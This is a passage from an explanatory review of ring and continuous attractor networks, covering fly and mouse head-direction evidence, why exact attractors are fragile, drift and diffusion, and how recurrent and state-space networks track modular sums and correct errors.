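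These results are evidence against a strong pull towards a few headings, but a weak pull could have gone undetected because the test for preferred headings used pauses of up to two seconds. A bump that started 20 degrees from a resting state and approached it with a time constant of 10 seconds would move only about 2 degrees in the first second. The flies also differed in how accurately they tracked their turns. Noorman and colleagues note that a fixed head and a ball heavier than the fly may have disturbed the signals from its movements.

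### What the fly's wiring adds

Researchers have traced the connections of the compass circuit in electron microscope images. Khona and Fiete conclude that its wiring and activity together match the model in which displaced copies of the ring push the bump in opposite directions.

Biswas, Stanoev and colleagues (2024), in *From the fly connectome to exact ring attractor dynamics*, asked whether the traced connections could hold a bump at every angle. They studied the compass neurons, which number fewer than 50, and a population of inhibitory neurons called Δ7. The images show how many synapses connect two neurons but not how strong those synapses are, so the team multiplied the counts by four adjustable factors, one for each combination of sending and receiving cell type. They also evened out irregularities in the wiring so that all eight groups had the same connections.

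Researchers have found three kinds of network that could hold a continuous range of headings. All three reproduce the observed activity of the compass neurons, but they predict different patterns in the Δ7 neurons, so recordings from those cells could help decide between them. The wiring is compatible with a ring attractor if the synapses have suitable strengths, but the synapse counts do not show that they do.

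### Head-direction cells in sleeping mice

Mammalian head-direction cells have no known ring-shaped arrangement in the brain, so researchers must infer the ring from how the cells fire together. Cells with preferred directions 20 degrees apart should usually be active together, while cells with opposite preferences should not. In a ring attractor, these relationships come from the connections between the cells, so they should persist when the animal's surroundings change, and Khona and Fiete report that they do.

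Sleep is a harder test because the animal is no longer looking around or turning its head. *Transformation of the head-direction signal into a spatial code* compared the correlations between pairs of cells during waking, REM sleep and non-REM sleep. In the anterodorsal thalamus, the correlations were almost perfectly preserved in both sleep stages, for the 164 pairs that carried the least information about the animal's location as well as the 202 pairs that carried the most. In the postsubiculum, the correlations were also preserved for pairs with little information about location, but much less well for those with the most. Some head-direction cells there evidently respond to other inputs too.

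The ring becomes visible when enough cells are recorded at once. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* analysed recordings from the two areas without using the mouse's measured heading. The activity formed a single connected one-dimensional shape with one hole, as expected of a ring, both when the mouse was awake and during REM sleep. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* also found the ring in the postsubiculum during REM sleep. The position on the ring drifted as if the sleeping mouse were turning. Because no real turns caused this drift, the ring must reflect the brain's internal activity.

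Khona and Fiete also describe mouse recordings in which equal turns moved the activity equal distances along the ring, and the activity returned to the ring after natural fluctuations away from it. They call the combined findings "arguably the most direct and compelling evidence of continuous attractor dynamics in the brain". But natural fluctuations are a weaker test than the laser experiments in flies, because the experimenter doesn't control their size or direction.

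Evidence for a similar mechanism comes from monkeys that had to remember the position of a target on a circle. Khona and Fiete report that a bump in the prefrontal cortex kept its shape during the delay but wandered along a one-dimensional path. The variance of its position grew in proportion to time, as the theory predicts, and the direction of this movement predicted the monkey's errors. The monkeys needed long training, so this circuit may have acquired its attractor through learning.

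### Missing evidence and rival explanations

The largest gap in the evidence is the wiring of the mammalian system. Noorman and colleagues write that nobody has yet been able to measure the pattern of connections between mammalian head-direction cells. The sleep recordings show that some part of the brain generates a ring, but the thalamus could be receiving it from elsewhere. A test like the one in flies would help. Researchers could shift the activity in one area and see whether the new heading remained after the stimulation ended.

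Khona and Fiete note that the full range of states in the fly's circuit is still unknown. The circuit might also help track position in two dimensions, in which case a single ring would not describe all of its activity.

The heading signal is not always stable. In disoriented rats studied by Grieves and colleagues, the cells' peak firing rates and directional tuning both declined steadily as the rats spun faster. The bump may have survived but slipped relative to the room, so that each cell fired at many different headings, or it may have broken down. Recording several cells at once could distinguish these possibilities, because a slipping bump would preserve the relationships between cells.

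In 2023, Park and colleagues proposed a more fundamental alternative, in which a network could store a heading in the relative phase of oscillators, without a ring of resting states. Suppose two groups of neurons both oscillate at 8 cycles per second. During a turn, one group speeds up to 8.25 cycles per second for one second and gains a quarter of a cycle on the other. When it slows down again, the 90-degree phase difference remains.

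The advantage of this scheme is that each oscillator is a limit cycle, which usually survives small changes in its connections, whereas similar changes can break a ring attractor into a few separate resting states. But the two frequencies must match closely, because a mismatch of 0.01 cycles per second would make the stored heading drift by 3.6 degrees per second. The oscillators must also interact only weakly, or their phases may lock together.

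Head-direction cells could be a readout of such a system, with each cell firing most at a particular phase difference. Their activity would then form a ring whether the animal was awake or asleep, even though the memory was stored elsewhere. The laser experiments make this unlikely for the fly's compass neurons, because exciting a readout should not change the stored heading. The mouse recordings do not rule it out as clearly.

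*Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* reports a direction signal in rodents that alternates between left and right in time with the theta rhythm, a regular oscillation of several cycles per second. The alternation continues in REM sleep. It shows that averaging over longer periods can hide fast changes in the signal, but it is not evidence that the brain stores heading as a phase difference.

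The ring attractor remains the leading account. In *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026) describe the insect and rodent systems as functionally equivalent ring attractors, but they consider how movement signals, landmarks and the attractor interact to be a central open problem. For example, when experimenters make visual cues disagree with a fly's own movements, the bump may partially follow the cues, jump or become unstable.

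### Four tests for any network

Researchers can apply the same tests to an artificial network if they can read the stored value from its state and change that state directly.

| Test | What to do | Result expected from a ring attractor | What a different result may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Remove all input that carries information about the value, then wait | The value stays the same, apart from slow random drift | Steady movement suggests a limit cycle; settling at a few values suggests discrete attractors |
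| Return after a push off the ring | Change the state so that it matches none of the network's normal states | The state returns to the ring | If the disturbance remains or grows, the ring does not attract nearby states |
| Retention of a push along the ring | Move the state to the one for a neighbouring value | The new value remains | A return to the old value suggests a discrete attractor or an input that still fixes the value |
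| Integration of velocity | Apply velocity inputs of different strengths and durations from many starting values | The change depends only on the total input and is the same from every starting value | Changes that depend on the starting value suggest an uneven ring or separately learned answers |

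## Why exact continuous attractors are fragile

A ring attractor can hold every angle only if the activity bump has no tendency to drift away from any of them. In the cosine model, the symmetry of the weights guarantees this. Real synapses are never that regular, and training does not set the weights of an artificial network exactly. Almost any small irregularity destroys the continuum of resting states and leaves a few isolated ones, or none.

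Mathematicians call this property structural instability. A bowl is structurally stable because a slight dent moves its lowest point but does not remove it. The level bottom of a circular trough is unstable because even a slight dent gives it a lowest point, and the ball eventually rolls there from almost anywhere in the trough. But if the dent is shallow, the ball may take a long time to arrive, so a broken continuous attractor can still be a good short-term memory.

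### A line attractor with two neurons

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two neurons that inhibit each other and receive a constant input of 1:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

Here x₁ and x₂ are the activities of the neurons, and the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero. The unit of time is the neurons' time constant. The first neuron is at rest when x₁ = 1 − x₂, and the second when x₂ = 1 − x₁. These two equations describe the same line, so the network can rest at any point between (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is a line attractor, a continuous attractor with two ends, and it can store a value as the difference between the two activities.

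A push that raises both activities equally decays quickly because its eigenvalue is −2. A push that raises one activity and lowers the other by the same amount persists because its eigenvalue is 0.

If the strength of the inhibition is *w* instead of 1, the eigenvalues become −1 − *w* and −1 + *w*. With *w* = 0.99, they are −1.99 and −0.01. The two lines now cross at a single point, where the neurons are equally active, and any stored difference shrinks towards zero. If the time constant is 0.1 seconds, the network loses 63 per cent of the difference in 10 seconds. With *w* = 1.01, the second eigenvalue is +0.01, so the difference grows until one neuron silences the other. The network then has two stable resting states, one at each end of the line, and an unstable one between them.

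Ságodi and colleagues also considered random changes to all four weights, including each neuron's connection to itself. The network then has one resting state with probability 3/4 and three with probability 1/4, because each end of the line has an even chance of becoming a stable resting state. If both ends become stable, an unstable state lies between them. If only one does, the activity always drifts to that end, and if neither does, it settles somewhere in between. The continuum survives only if the two lines still coincide exactly, which has zero probability for a random change.

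### Rings break up too

The same team tested the ring model of Noorman and colleagues with six neurons, J_E = 4 and J_I = −2.4. Adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each weight broke the continuous ring of resting states into between 2 and 12 isolated ones. Over a range of sizes of weight change, the number of resting states depended only on the pattern of the changes.

Some other ring models have a true continuum only with infinitely many neurons. Ságodi and colleagues found that one such model with *N* neurons had *N* stable states around the ring even before they disturbed it. Another usually settled at a few points on the ring, but in one case its activity kept moving around the ring.

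Irregular changes to the weights damage a continuous attractor because they make some angles different from others. A uniform change can be harmless. For example, in a ring with so many neurons that the angles are effectively continuous, making every J_E weight 1 per cent stronger narrows the bump slightly, but all angles remain equivalent.

### What survives a small change

Although the resting states disappear, the ring usually remains. Ságodi and colleagues explain this with the persistent manifold theorem, a special case of a result by Neil Fenichel. It applies to a continuous attractor that is connected, closed and bounded, such as a ring, if nearby states return to it at a rate that stays above some positive minimum. The network's equations must also be smooth, and the change to them must be small enough.

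Under these conditions, the altered network has a curve or surface, called the slow manifold, that is close to the original one and has the same shape. Nearby states still return to it, and a state on it can leave only at an edge, if there is one. But the state now drifts along the manifold at a speed proportional to the size of the change. In the trough analogy, the walls are still steep but the bottom is slightly uneven.

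The theorem does not specify how small "sufficiently small" is. In very small versions of one ring model, Ságodi and colleagues found that the ring disappeared and only a plane of slow states remained. The theorem also requires an extra condition for networks with threshold-linear neurons, because their response has a kink at zero.

The slow manifold gives a simple limit on how quickly the memory can deteriorate:

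average error after time *t* ≤ *t* × greatest drift speed

A state can drift no further than its maximum speed multiplied by the elapsed time. If the drift never exceeds 0.001 radians per second, the error is at most 0.6 degrees after 10 seconds and 3.4 degrees after a minute. On a ring, this limit stops being informative once it reaches 180 degrees, because no angle can be wrong by more than that.

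Ságodi and colleagues also prove a converse. If a network has an attracting slow manifold, a change to its dynamics no larger than the greatest drift speed would turn it into an exact continuous attractor. The greatest drift speed therefore measures how far the network is from being exact. But the proof allows any change to the equations, so adjusting the weights alone may not be enough.

### Seven wells on a ring

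If the state drifts in the same direction everywhere on a slow ring, the ring has become a limit cycle. For example, if the two side rings of a head-direction circuit have slightly different gains, the bump may creep around the ring indefinitely while the head is still.

Otherwise the drift has to change direction somewhere on the ring, and it must change back before the ring closes, so the changes come in pairs. The state is stable where the drift converges from both sides and unstable where it diverges, and these stable and unstable points alternate around the ring.

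Suppose that small irregularities produce this drift:

angle speed = −0.01 sin(7 × angle) radians per second

The ring has seven stable angles, or wells, about 51.4 degrees apart, starting at 0 degrees. An unstable angle lies halfway between each pair of neighboring wells. The stored angle drifts at most 0.01 radians per second, so after 10 seconds the error is at most 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees. The average error over all stored angles is about 3.6 degrees.

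The equation has an exact solution, which gives these values:

| Stored angle | After 10 seconds | After 60 seconds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.5° | 0.1° | 0° |
| 20° | 15.4° | 0.7° | 0° |
| 25° | 24.3° | 5.4° | 0° |
| 30° | 33.8° | 50.5° | 51.4° |

In the long run, a stored angle can be wrong by up to about 26 degrees, half the distance between two wells. Angles of 25 and 30 degrees lie on opposite sides of an unstable point, so they end up in different wells. Near a well, small displacements fade with a time constant of about 14 seconds, too slowly for a one-second test to detect.

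A limit cycle with a constant speed of 0.01 radians per second has the same maximum drift speed, so its error is also at most 0.1 radians after 10 seconds. But after about five minutes, every stored angle is wrong by 180 degrees. A short test may therefore not distinguish two rings that behave very differently later.

### Networks trained to integrate angular velocity

Training could in principle find a solution unlike any of these rings. To see what it does find, Ságodi and colleagues trained recurrent networks on two tasks. The first was to integrate angular velocity. In each trial, a network received a smoothly varying velocity for 256 steps and had to output the sine and cosine of the accumulated angle. In the second task, which resembled the memory experiments with monkeys, the network received the position of a target on a circle and had to output it after a delay of 50 to 400 steps.

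The team used ordinary recurrent networks with three response functions, and two gated types, the LSTM and the GRU, which learn how much of their old state to keep at each step. They trained ten networks of each type with 64, 128 and 256 hidden units, but halved these sizes for the LSTMs to match the number of parameters. They added noise to the networks' states during training.

To find the slow manifold, they ran each trained network without noise for 16 times the length of a trial. They selected the slowest parts of its trajectories, fitted a closed curve through them and looked for places where the drift changed direction. They analysed only networks whose normalized squared error was below 1 per cent.

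The successful networks had a slow manifold with the shape the task required, which was a ring for a single angle. Most often, the ring had alternating stable and unstable points. Less commonly, the activity settled into limit cycles on a doughnut-shaped surface, which stored the angle even though the activity kept moving. In two networks examined in detail, one eigenvalue stayed close to zero all along the ring and the others were clearly separated from it, so the activity returned to the ring much faster than it drifted along it.

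Over the 256 steps of a trial, the networks' average error stayed within the limit set by their greatest drift speed. Their average long-run error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as it would be with evenly spaced wells, where *n* wells give an average error of 90/*n* degrees. Networks with similar errors at 256 steps could have very different errors later, so training on short trials selected for slow drift but not for a particular number of wells.

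These results depend partly on the method. The networks had a linear output, which rules out some ways of storing an angle with oscillations, and the noise during training favoured rings that attract nearby states.

The design of the network also affects how flat the ring is. In *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained GRUs and LSTMs on the same velocity task, and most of the networks developed alternating stable and unstable points. The team compared them with networks that use divisive normalization, in which a second group of units tracks overall activity and divides each neuron's input accordingly. About 90 per cent of the networks with divisive normalization formed a reliable ring, compared with less than half of the GRUs and LSTMs.

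The rings with divisive normalization were also flatter. On the velocity task, Gu and colleagues counted more unstable points than stable ones, along with some marginal points, which neither attract nor repel nearby states. Since stable and unstable points must alternate on a closed loop, the search probably missed some very shallow wells or classified them as marginal. When the team replaced division with subtraction, the rings had many stable points on the velocity task, but both versions had mostly marginal points on the delay task. A network that can hold an angle therefore cannot necessarily rotate it smoothly.

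### How much error a trained ring can tolerate

Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, measured the fragility of trained rings directly. They built networks of about 400 neurons from the traced wiring of four flies, then trained the neurons' gains to hold a heading without velocity input, keeping the synapse counts fixed. 36 of the 40 networks learned this, with errors of 0.3 to 1.6 degrees after 40 steps.

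Yad and Nabila then made all the weights 1 per cent stronger or weaker in two networks per fly. The errors rose to between 10 and 28 degrees, and a 2 per cent change raised them to between 21 and 51 degrees. Small changes can have large effects because they compound. If each step multiplies a displacement by 1.01 instead of 1, the displacement is about 49 per cent larger after 40 steps. A uniform change would not harm a fully symmetric ring, so these networks evidently depended on a precise balance of weights.

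Adding random variation to the weights and activity during training made the networks more robust but less accurate. With unchanged weights, the median error was 0.6 degrees in networks trained without noise and 7.9, 11.7 and 21.4 degrees in those trained with increasing noise. When Yad and Nabila made all weights 5 per cent weaker, the corresponding errors were 67, 46, 25 and 22 degrees. The persistent manifold theorem guarantees that a slow ring survives a small enough change, but the tolerable change may be smaller than 1 per cent.

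### Exact tuning in small rings

Noorman and colleagues show that the cosine model can hold a continuous range of angles with as few as four neurons, though theorists used to assume that a ring with so few could not. A network of *N* neurons has N − 3 exact tunings, values of J_E at which the bump can rest at any angle. With six neurons, these are 2.4, 4 and 12. The fly's compass neurons form eight groups, and a ring of eight units has five exact tunings.

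Each tuning corresponds to a fixed number of active neurons. As long as the same neurons are active, a threshold-linear network follows linear equations. At an exact tuning, one eigenvalue of these equations is zero, so the network has a short line attractor. As the bump turns, one neuron falls silent just as another becomes active, and a new line attractor replaces the old one. These short lines form a complete ring.

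When J_E lies between two exact tunings, the number of active neurons alternates as the bump moves. The bump drifts toward a stable angle while fewer neurons are active and away from an unstable angle while more are active. A six-neuron ring has six stable angles, or wells, 60 degrees apart. According to the formulas of Noorman and colleagues, the wells have a time constant of 10 seconds if J_E is 3.96 instead of 4, an error of 1 per cent, but only 0.4 seconds if J_E is 3.

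Noorman and colleagues list three signs of such a discrete system:

- Without input, the bump drifts to a few preferred angles.
- Slow turns do not move the bump continuously. With J_E = 3.96, the wells pull hardest nearly 30 degrees from their centres, where they move the bump at about 3 degrees per second. A velocity signal for a slower turn shifts the bump a little, but then the bump gets stuck. With J_E = 3, the threshold is about 38 degrees per second.
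- Faster turns move the bump unevenly. If the head turns at 9 degrees per second and the threshold is 3, the speed of the bump varies between about 6 and 12 degrees per second.

Because of this threshold, small errors in the weights can cause large errors in integration. A slow 90-degree head turn may leave the stored heading almost unchanged, while a fast turn through the same angle updates it almost fully. The grid-cell network of Burak and Fiete that failed to follow slow running had the same problem, and larger networks were less prone to it.

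Large rings also tolerate more error in their weights. Noorman and colleagues calculate that the acceptable error around a given exact value of J_E grows in proportion to *N*. Larger networks have more exact values, so the total range of acceptable values grows at least with the square of *N*. A small ring can therefore match a large one only if its weights are much more precise. For a network of fixed size, larger exact values of J_E produce narrower bumps and are more robust to tuning errors and noise.

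### Drift and diffusion

Even a perfectly tuned ring loses information if its neurons are noisy. *Stability of working memory in continuous attractor networks* separates two effects. Fixed irregularities in the connections cause drift, which always moves a given stored angle in the same direction. Random spiking causes diffusion, which moves the angle unpredictably. In the model, both effects are weaker if use temporarily strengthens synapses and stronger if use temporarily weakens them.

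Diffusion limits how long a memory can stay accurate. When Burak and Fiete added realistic spiking variability to their noise-free simulations, the networks could integrate accurately for at most 1 to 10 minutes, depending on their size and noise level.

*Slow diffusive dynamics in a chaotic balanced neural network* points out that a readout might correct for systematic drift but cannot undo random diffusion. In the example with seven wells, a readout that knew the drift equation could recover the original angle after 10 seconds. After a minute it would need great precision, because angles that started at 5 and 20 degrees would be only about 0.6 degrees apart, and a little noise would make them indistinguishable.

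Wells can also protect a memory from noise. Suppose noise on a flat ring increases the squared error by 1 square degree per second. The typical error is then about 3 degrees after 10 seconds, 10 degrees after 100 seconds and 30 degrees after 15 minutes. On the ring with seven wells, the same noise typically moves the state only about 2.7 degrees from the centre of its well. Settling into the nearest well adds a typical error of about 15 degrees at the start, so the flat ring is more accurate for almost four minutes, and the ring with wells is more accurate after that. Gu and colleagues found the same trade-off in their trained networks. In the flat rings with divisive normalization, a random walk gradually erased the stored angle, while the wells in the version with subtraction limited the long-term error.

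*Fundamental bound on the persistence and capacity of short-term memory* (Koyluoglu, Pertzov and colleagues, 2017) compared the predictions of diffusion with human memory for the orientations of coloured bars. Diffusion is faster in smaller rings, so if six remembered bars each have their own ring and the rings split a fixed number of neurons, the squared error for each bar should grow six times as fast as for a single bar.

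The volunteers' errors did not fit the model. Longer delays made recall clearly worse with six bars but had no significant effect with one, and reducing the number of bars helped more than the model predicted. Koyluoglu and colleagues suggest that the brain may encode the information redundantly before storing it, and an information-theoretic limit based on this idea matched the data better. The result counts against the simplest version of continuous attractors, in which each ring directly holds one remembered angle, but it does not rule out continuous attractors in general.

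### Is an approximate continuous attractor a testable claim?

If a network's state drifts toward even one preferred angle, the network does not have an exact continuous attractor. The claim that it has an approximate one is harder to refute, because any network that remembers an angle for a while must lose it slowly. If "approximate" allowed any number of stable angles and any speed of drift, the claim would mean little more than that the network has a memory.

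Ságodi and colleagues set four conditions. The correspondence between the network's states and the remembered values must be smooth and approximately one to one. The remembered value must drift at a limited speed. The memory must survive both noise in the network's activity and small changes to the network itself. These conditions imply a slow manifold that attracts nearby states.

The conditions exclude some systems. Ságodi and colleagues examined networks built by another method to have a slow ring. Small pushes within the plane of the ring decayed, but pushes out of that plane typically sent the activity away from the ring, even when they were a thousand times smaller. These networks drift slowly along a circle, but ordinary noise would destroy their memory.

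The conditions do not specify how slow the drift must be, so an experimenter has to choose a duration and an acceptable error. The ring with seven wells is a good approximation if errors of up to 6 degrees are acceptable for 10 seconds, but not if the memory has to last five minutes. The speed of drift along the ring relative to movement off it also matters. In the example bump with J_E = 4, errors in height and width fade with time constants below 0.2 seconds, roughly 80 times faster than displacements fade in the seven wells. In the six-neuron ring with J_E = 3, displacements along the ring fade in 0.4 seconds, and the two timescales are barely separated.

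Yad and Nabila chose such a criterion before their main experiment. The activity had to form a ring and return to it at least five times as fast as it drifted along it. Of their 36 trained networks, 31 passed. When they silenced a group of inhibitory neurons in those 31, 26 failed. A network can therefore clearly fail the test, although the factor of five is a matter of judgement.

The claim is weaker when Ságodi and colleagues extend it to networks whose activity never settles. They allow fast movement as long as it does not affect the decoded value, which is how the doughnut-shaped solutions qualify. The result therefore depends on the decoder. With enough freedom in choosing it, a researcher might find a slowly changing angle in activity that the rest of the network does not use as a memory. Researchers could help rule this out by changing the supposed angle directly and checking whether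 the network's later output changes with it.

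## Counting around a cycle in recurrent networks

A running sum modulo 6 has only six possible values. If the inputs are 4, 5 and 3, the sums are 4, 3 and 0, because the count starts again from zero at 6. A recurrent network can compute such sums by reading one number at a time and updating its hidden state, the vector of activities that it carries from one step to the next. Unlike a head-direction circuit, which must be able to hold any angle, the network only has to hold six values, so any state between those for 3 and 4 is an error that it could correct. Some trained networks do correct such errors, while others only keep them small and fail on long enough sequences.

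### A sum as a rotation

The six values can be six points on a circle, 60 degrees apart. Let the state *h* be a point on this circle that starts at 0 degrees, and let each input *a* turn it by 60*a* degrees:

new h = R(60° × a) h

R(θ) is the matrix that rotates a two-dimensional vector by the angle θ. The inputs 4, 5 and 3 turn the state by 240, 300 and 180 degrees. Successive rotations add, so the total is 720 degrees, or two full turns, which brings the state back to 0. To read out the sum, the network computes the dot product of the state with each of the six points and picks the point with the largest, which is the nearest one.

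The input acts as a velocity, setting how far the state turns regardless of where it starts. Ebrahimi and Memisevic (2025) prove in *Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks* that the construction works for any modulus *m* if the input *a* turns the state by 360*a*/*m* degrees.

The rotation matrix has to depend on the input. Ebrahimi and Memisevic achieve this with a bilinear update, in which each new activity is a weighted sum of products, each of one old activity and one component of the input vector *x*:

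new h_i = Σ_jk W_ijk h_j x_k

For any given input, the new state is a linear function of the old state. A single real number would not be enough for a cycle of six, because multiplying it by a fixed factor can only change its size or flip its sign. Flipping the sign is enough for parity, the sum modulo 2.

### Rotation angles in trained networks

In one of the models Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained, the 256 activities form 128 pairs, and each input rotates each pair by a learned angle. For sums modulo 10, they measured how far the input 1 rotated each pair, in units of 36 degrees, and called this the pair's harmonic. In an exact solution, every pair that the readout uses has a whole-number harmonic.

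A pair with harmonic 1 places the ten sums around the circle in order. With harmonic 3, each 1 turns the pair by 108 degrees, so the sums occupy the same ten points in a different order. A pair with harmonic 5 turns by 180 degrees and only shows whether the sum is odd or even, while a pair with harmonic 2 only shows the sum modulo 5. Together, these last two pairs would be enough to identify the sum.

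Networks can also learn rotations that nobody built into them. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained an ordinary recurrent network with 256 tanh units to add two numbers modulo 113. Its final hidden state represented the sum as a position on each of six circles. Raising the sum by 1 moved the state about 19, 48, 64, 92, 150 and 172 degrees around the respective circles. Removing any one circle from the readout left accuracy at or above 99.4 per cent, but removing four reduced it to 28 per cent, and removing all six to chance.

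Using several circles makes the sums easier to tell apart. Neighbouring sums would be only 3.2 degrees apart on a single circle with harmonic 1, but they are nearly opposite each other on one of the network's six circles. The network added only two numbers, so the experiment does not measure errors in long counts.

Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained their models on sequences of 2 to 10 numbers and tested them on sequences of 500, with accuracy rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the training lengths, the model with built-in rotations scored 1.00 for all six moduli. At length 500, it scored 1.00 for moduli 2 and 5, 0.66 for 10, 0.37 for 25, and 0.00 for 3 and 50. Since it failed at 3 and succeeded at 5, the size of the modulus cannot be the only reason accuracy dropped.

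Small errors in the angles would explain this pattern. On a harmonic-1 circle with ten sums, each sum is 18 degrees from the midpoint between it and its neighbour. Over ten steps, an average error just under 1.8 degrees per step would never change an answer, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove it. Over 500 steps, the average error has to stay below 0.036 degrees per step to keep the answer correct.

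### Half a degree per step

Suppose that a network counts modulo 6 and turns by 60.5 degrees instead of 60 for each input of 1. After one step the error is 0.5 degrees, and after 20 steps it is 10 degrees. After 60 steps it reaches 30 degrees, the midpoint between two states, and from then on the network gives the wrong sum. For a cycle of *k* states and a steady error of ε degrees per step:

steps until failure = (180/k)/ε

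Random errors build up more slowly. With a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees per step, the typical error reaches 30 degrees only after 3,600 steps.

Now suppose the network moves its state to the nearest of the six points after every step. A turn of 60.5 degrees leaves the state half a degree past the right point, and the correction removes that half degree before the next input arrives, so the error does not accumulate over many steps.

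Even a weak correction keeps the count right indefinitely. If each step removes 10 per cent of the existing error and adds 0.5 degrees, the error levels off at 5 degrees, far from the midpoint, because the amount removed then equals the amount added.

### Why affine updates cannot correct errors

The rotation solution is an example of an affine recurrence, an update that multiplies the old state by a matrix and adds a vector, both of which depend only on the current input *x*:

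new h = A(x) h + b(x)

For the rotation solution, A(x) is a rotation matrix and b(x) is zero. Mamba and other state-space models, which are recurrent architectures that some language models use, also have affine updates. A computer can process a whole sequence of affine updates in parallel.

Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that an affine network that tracks its states exactly cannot correct errors in the directions that separate those states. Some input sequences, such as six 1s in a row, leave every sum unchanged. Several affine updates combine into one affine update, so such a sequence changes the state from *h* to F(h) = Ah + b, for some matrix *A* and vector *b*.

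Let c_0 to c_5 be the hidden states that represent the six sums. If the network is exact, the sequence returns each of them to itself:

A c_i + b = c_i

Subtracting the equation for the sum *j* from the equation for the sum *i* removes *b*:

A (c_i − c_j) = c_i − c_j

The matrix therefore leaves every difference between two states unchanged, and also every combination of such differences. If an error δ is such a combination, then Aδ = δ, and:

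F(c_i + δ) = c_i + δ

The sequence returns the state with exactly the same error as before.

With six points on a circle, these differences cover every direction in the plane. An exact affine network therefore cannot correct the distance of its state from the centre any more than the angle. Rescaling the state to a fixed length after each rotation would give the network the stability of a ring attractor, with errors in length disappearing and errors in angle remaining. (Rescaling is not an affine operation.)

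The proof assumes exact tracking, which training rarely achieves. Chung and colleagues show that in a nearly exact network, each return sequence adds a small error, and the total grows in proportion to time if the errors point in a consistent direction. In the 60.5-degree example, six inputs of 1 add an error of 3 degrees, so after ten rounds the state is off by 30 degrees, halfway to the next one.

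The result also covers networks that use several hidden states for the same sum, as long as the return sequence preserves the average state for each sum and these averages differ. It does not cover state-dependent recurrence, where the update's effect on a small error depends on the current state.

A network can track parity with a single number, h. An affine network can use the states 1 and −1 and the rule h → −h for each input of 1. If h is 1.1 instead of 1, it alternates between −1.1 and 1.1, and the error never shrinks. With the rule h → −tanh(2h), the two states are about 0.96 and −0.96. Because tanh is nearly flat there, each step reduces a small error to about a sixth of its size.

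### Training to length 60 and testing to length 1,000

Chung and colleagues tested the theory by training many kinds of recurrent network on running sums modulo 6 and on two other tasks. They started with sequences of length 2 and lengthened them in stages to 60. They trained 81 versions of each model for each task and number of layers, then tested them at lengths from 100 to 1,000. The table gives the greatest length at which each model's best version was at least 90 per cent accurate on sums modulo 6. "Failed" means that no version learned the task up to length 60, and 60 means that the model learned the task but was less than 90 per cent accurate at 100.

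| Model | What happens to the state at each step | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Positive factors scale each number | Failed | 60 |
| Negative Mamba | Positive or negative factors scale each number | 100 | 200 |
| Mamba-3 | Pairs of numbers rotate and shrink | 100 | 100 |
| AUSSM | Pairs of numbers rotate | 200 | 100 |
| Linear RNN | A fixed matrix mixes all the numbers | Failed | 60 |
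| Gated DeltaNet | An input-dependent matrix partly overwrites a stored matrix | Failed | 100 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | Several such changes follow one another | 400 | 200 |
| Token-gated RNN | A matrix mixes the numbers and the input scales the result | 300 | 400 |
| tanh RNN | A matrix mixes the numbers and tanh bends the result | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | A matrix mixes the numbers; input and old state scale the result | 1,000 | 1,000 |

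Only the last two models are state-dependent, and only they reached the maximum length, which they did with all three random seeds (starting points for training). Results for most affine models that got beyond length 60 varied between seeds. For example, the one-layer Token-gated RNN reached 300 in its best run but averaged 233.

AUSSM can represent the rotation solution exactly, but it got no further than 200. Evidently, being able to represent a solution does not ensure that training finds it precisely enough.

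Some affine models did better than the theorem might suggest. On parity, AUSSM and the Token-gated RNN reached 1,000 with one layer, and Negative Mamba and Gated DeltaProduct did so with one layer or two. Parity tolerates larger errors because its two states lie on opposite sides of the circle, so the midpoint between them is 90 degrees from each state instead of 30. An uncorrected error can also flip its sign at each step, as in the example with 1.1, without changing the answer.

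The third task was to track the order of three objects as the inputs rearranged them. It also has six states, but the order in which the inputs arrive matters. A two-layer Token-gated RNN reached length 1,000 in its best run but averaged 467 over three seeds. Passing at length 1,000 therefore does not prove that a network corrects errors.

### What predicts failure

Chung and colleagues tested for correction directly by adding a little noise to the hidden state at step 20 and comparing the disturbed run with an undisturbed one that received the same inputs. They used the one-layer networks for the three-object task, not those for the cycle of six. In the two state-dependent models, the difference between the runs shrank to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size.

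In Negative Mamba, about half the difference was left after 80 steps. The factors that shrink the error also shrink the distances between the states, so this is not correction. By step 500, the Token-gated RNN had amplified the difference by a factor of about 400 billion, but its states had also moved apart, and it could still do the task at that length.

The size of an error therefore matters less than its size relative to the distance between states. Chung and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

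q = average distance of a state from the centre of its group / smallest distance between two centres

A group contains all the hidden states that should give the same answer, and the distances count only differences that affect the readout. When *q* is below 0.5, a state at the average distance is closer to its own group's centre than to any other group's. In the state-dependent models *q* stayed below 0.5 throughout, but in the affine models it either started too high or later rose past 0.5.

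The step at which *q* crossed 0.5 predicted the greatest length a network could handle, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales across 107 runs. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a readout cannot distinguish groups that overlap. But the median of *q* was 0.97 when the networks failed, so crossing 0.5 gave advance warning.

Only some kinds of state-dependent nonlinearity let networks learn the task. Networks with ReLU (which sets negative values to zero), or with units that output the larger or smaller of two inputs, also tracked the three objects for 1,000 steps. Networks that only rescaled the whole vector could not learn the task. Chung and colleagues suggest that rescaling affects nearly all directions between states equally, so it cannot pull a state towards one particular answer.

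### Exact transitions without correction

An affine network that makes no errors needs no correction. In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) studied networks that change their state by Householder reflections, each of which mirrors the state across a plane (or a hyperplane in higher dimensions). Two successive reflections make a rotation. In the standard version, the network also adds a vector that depends on the input.

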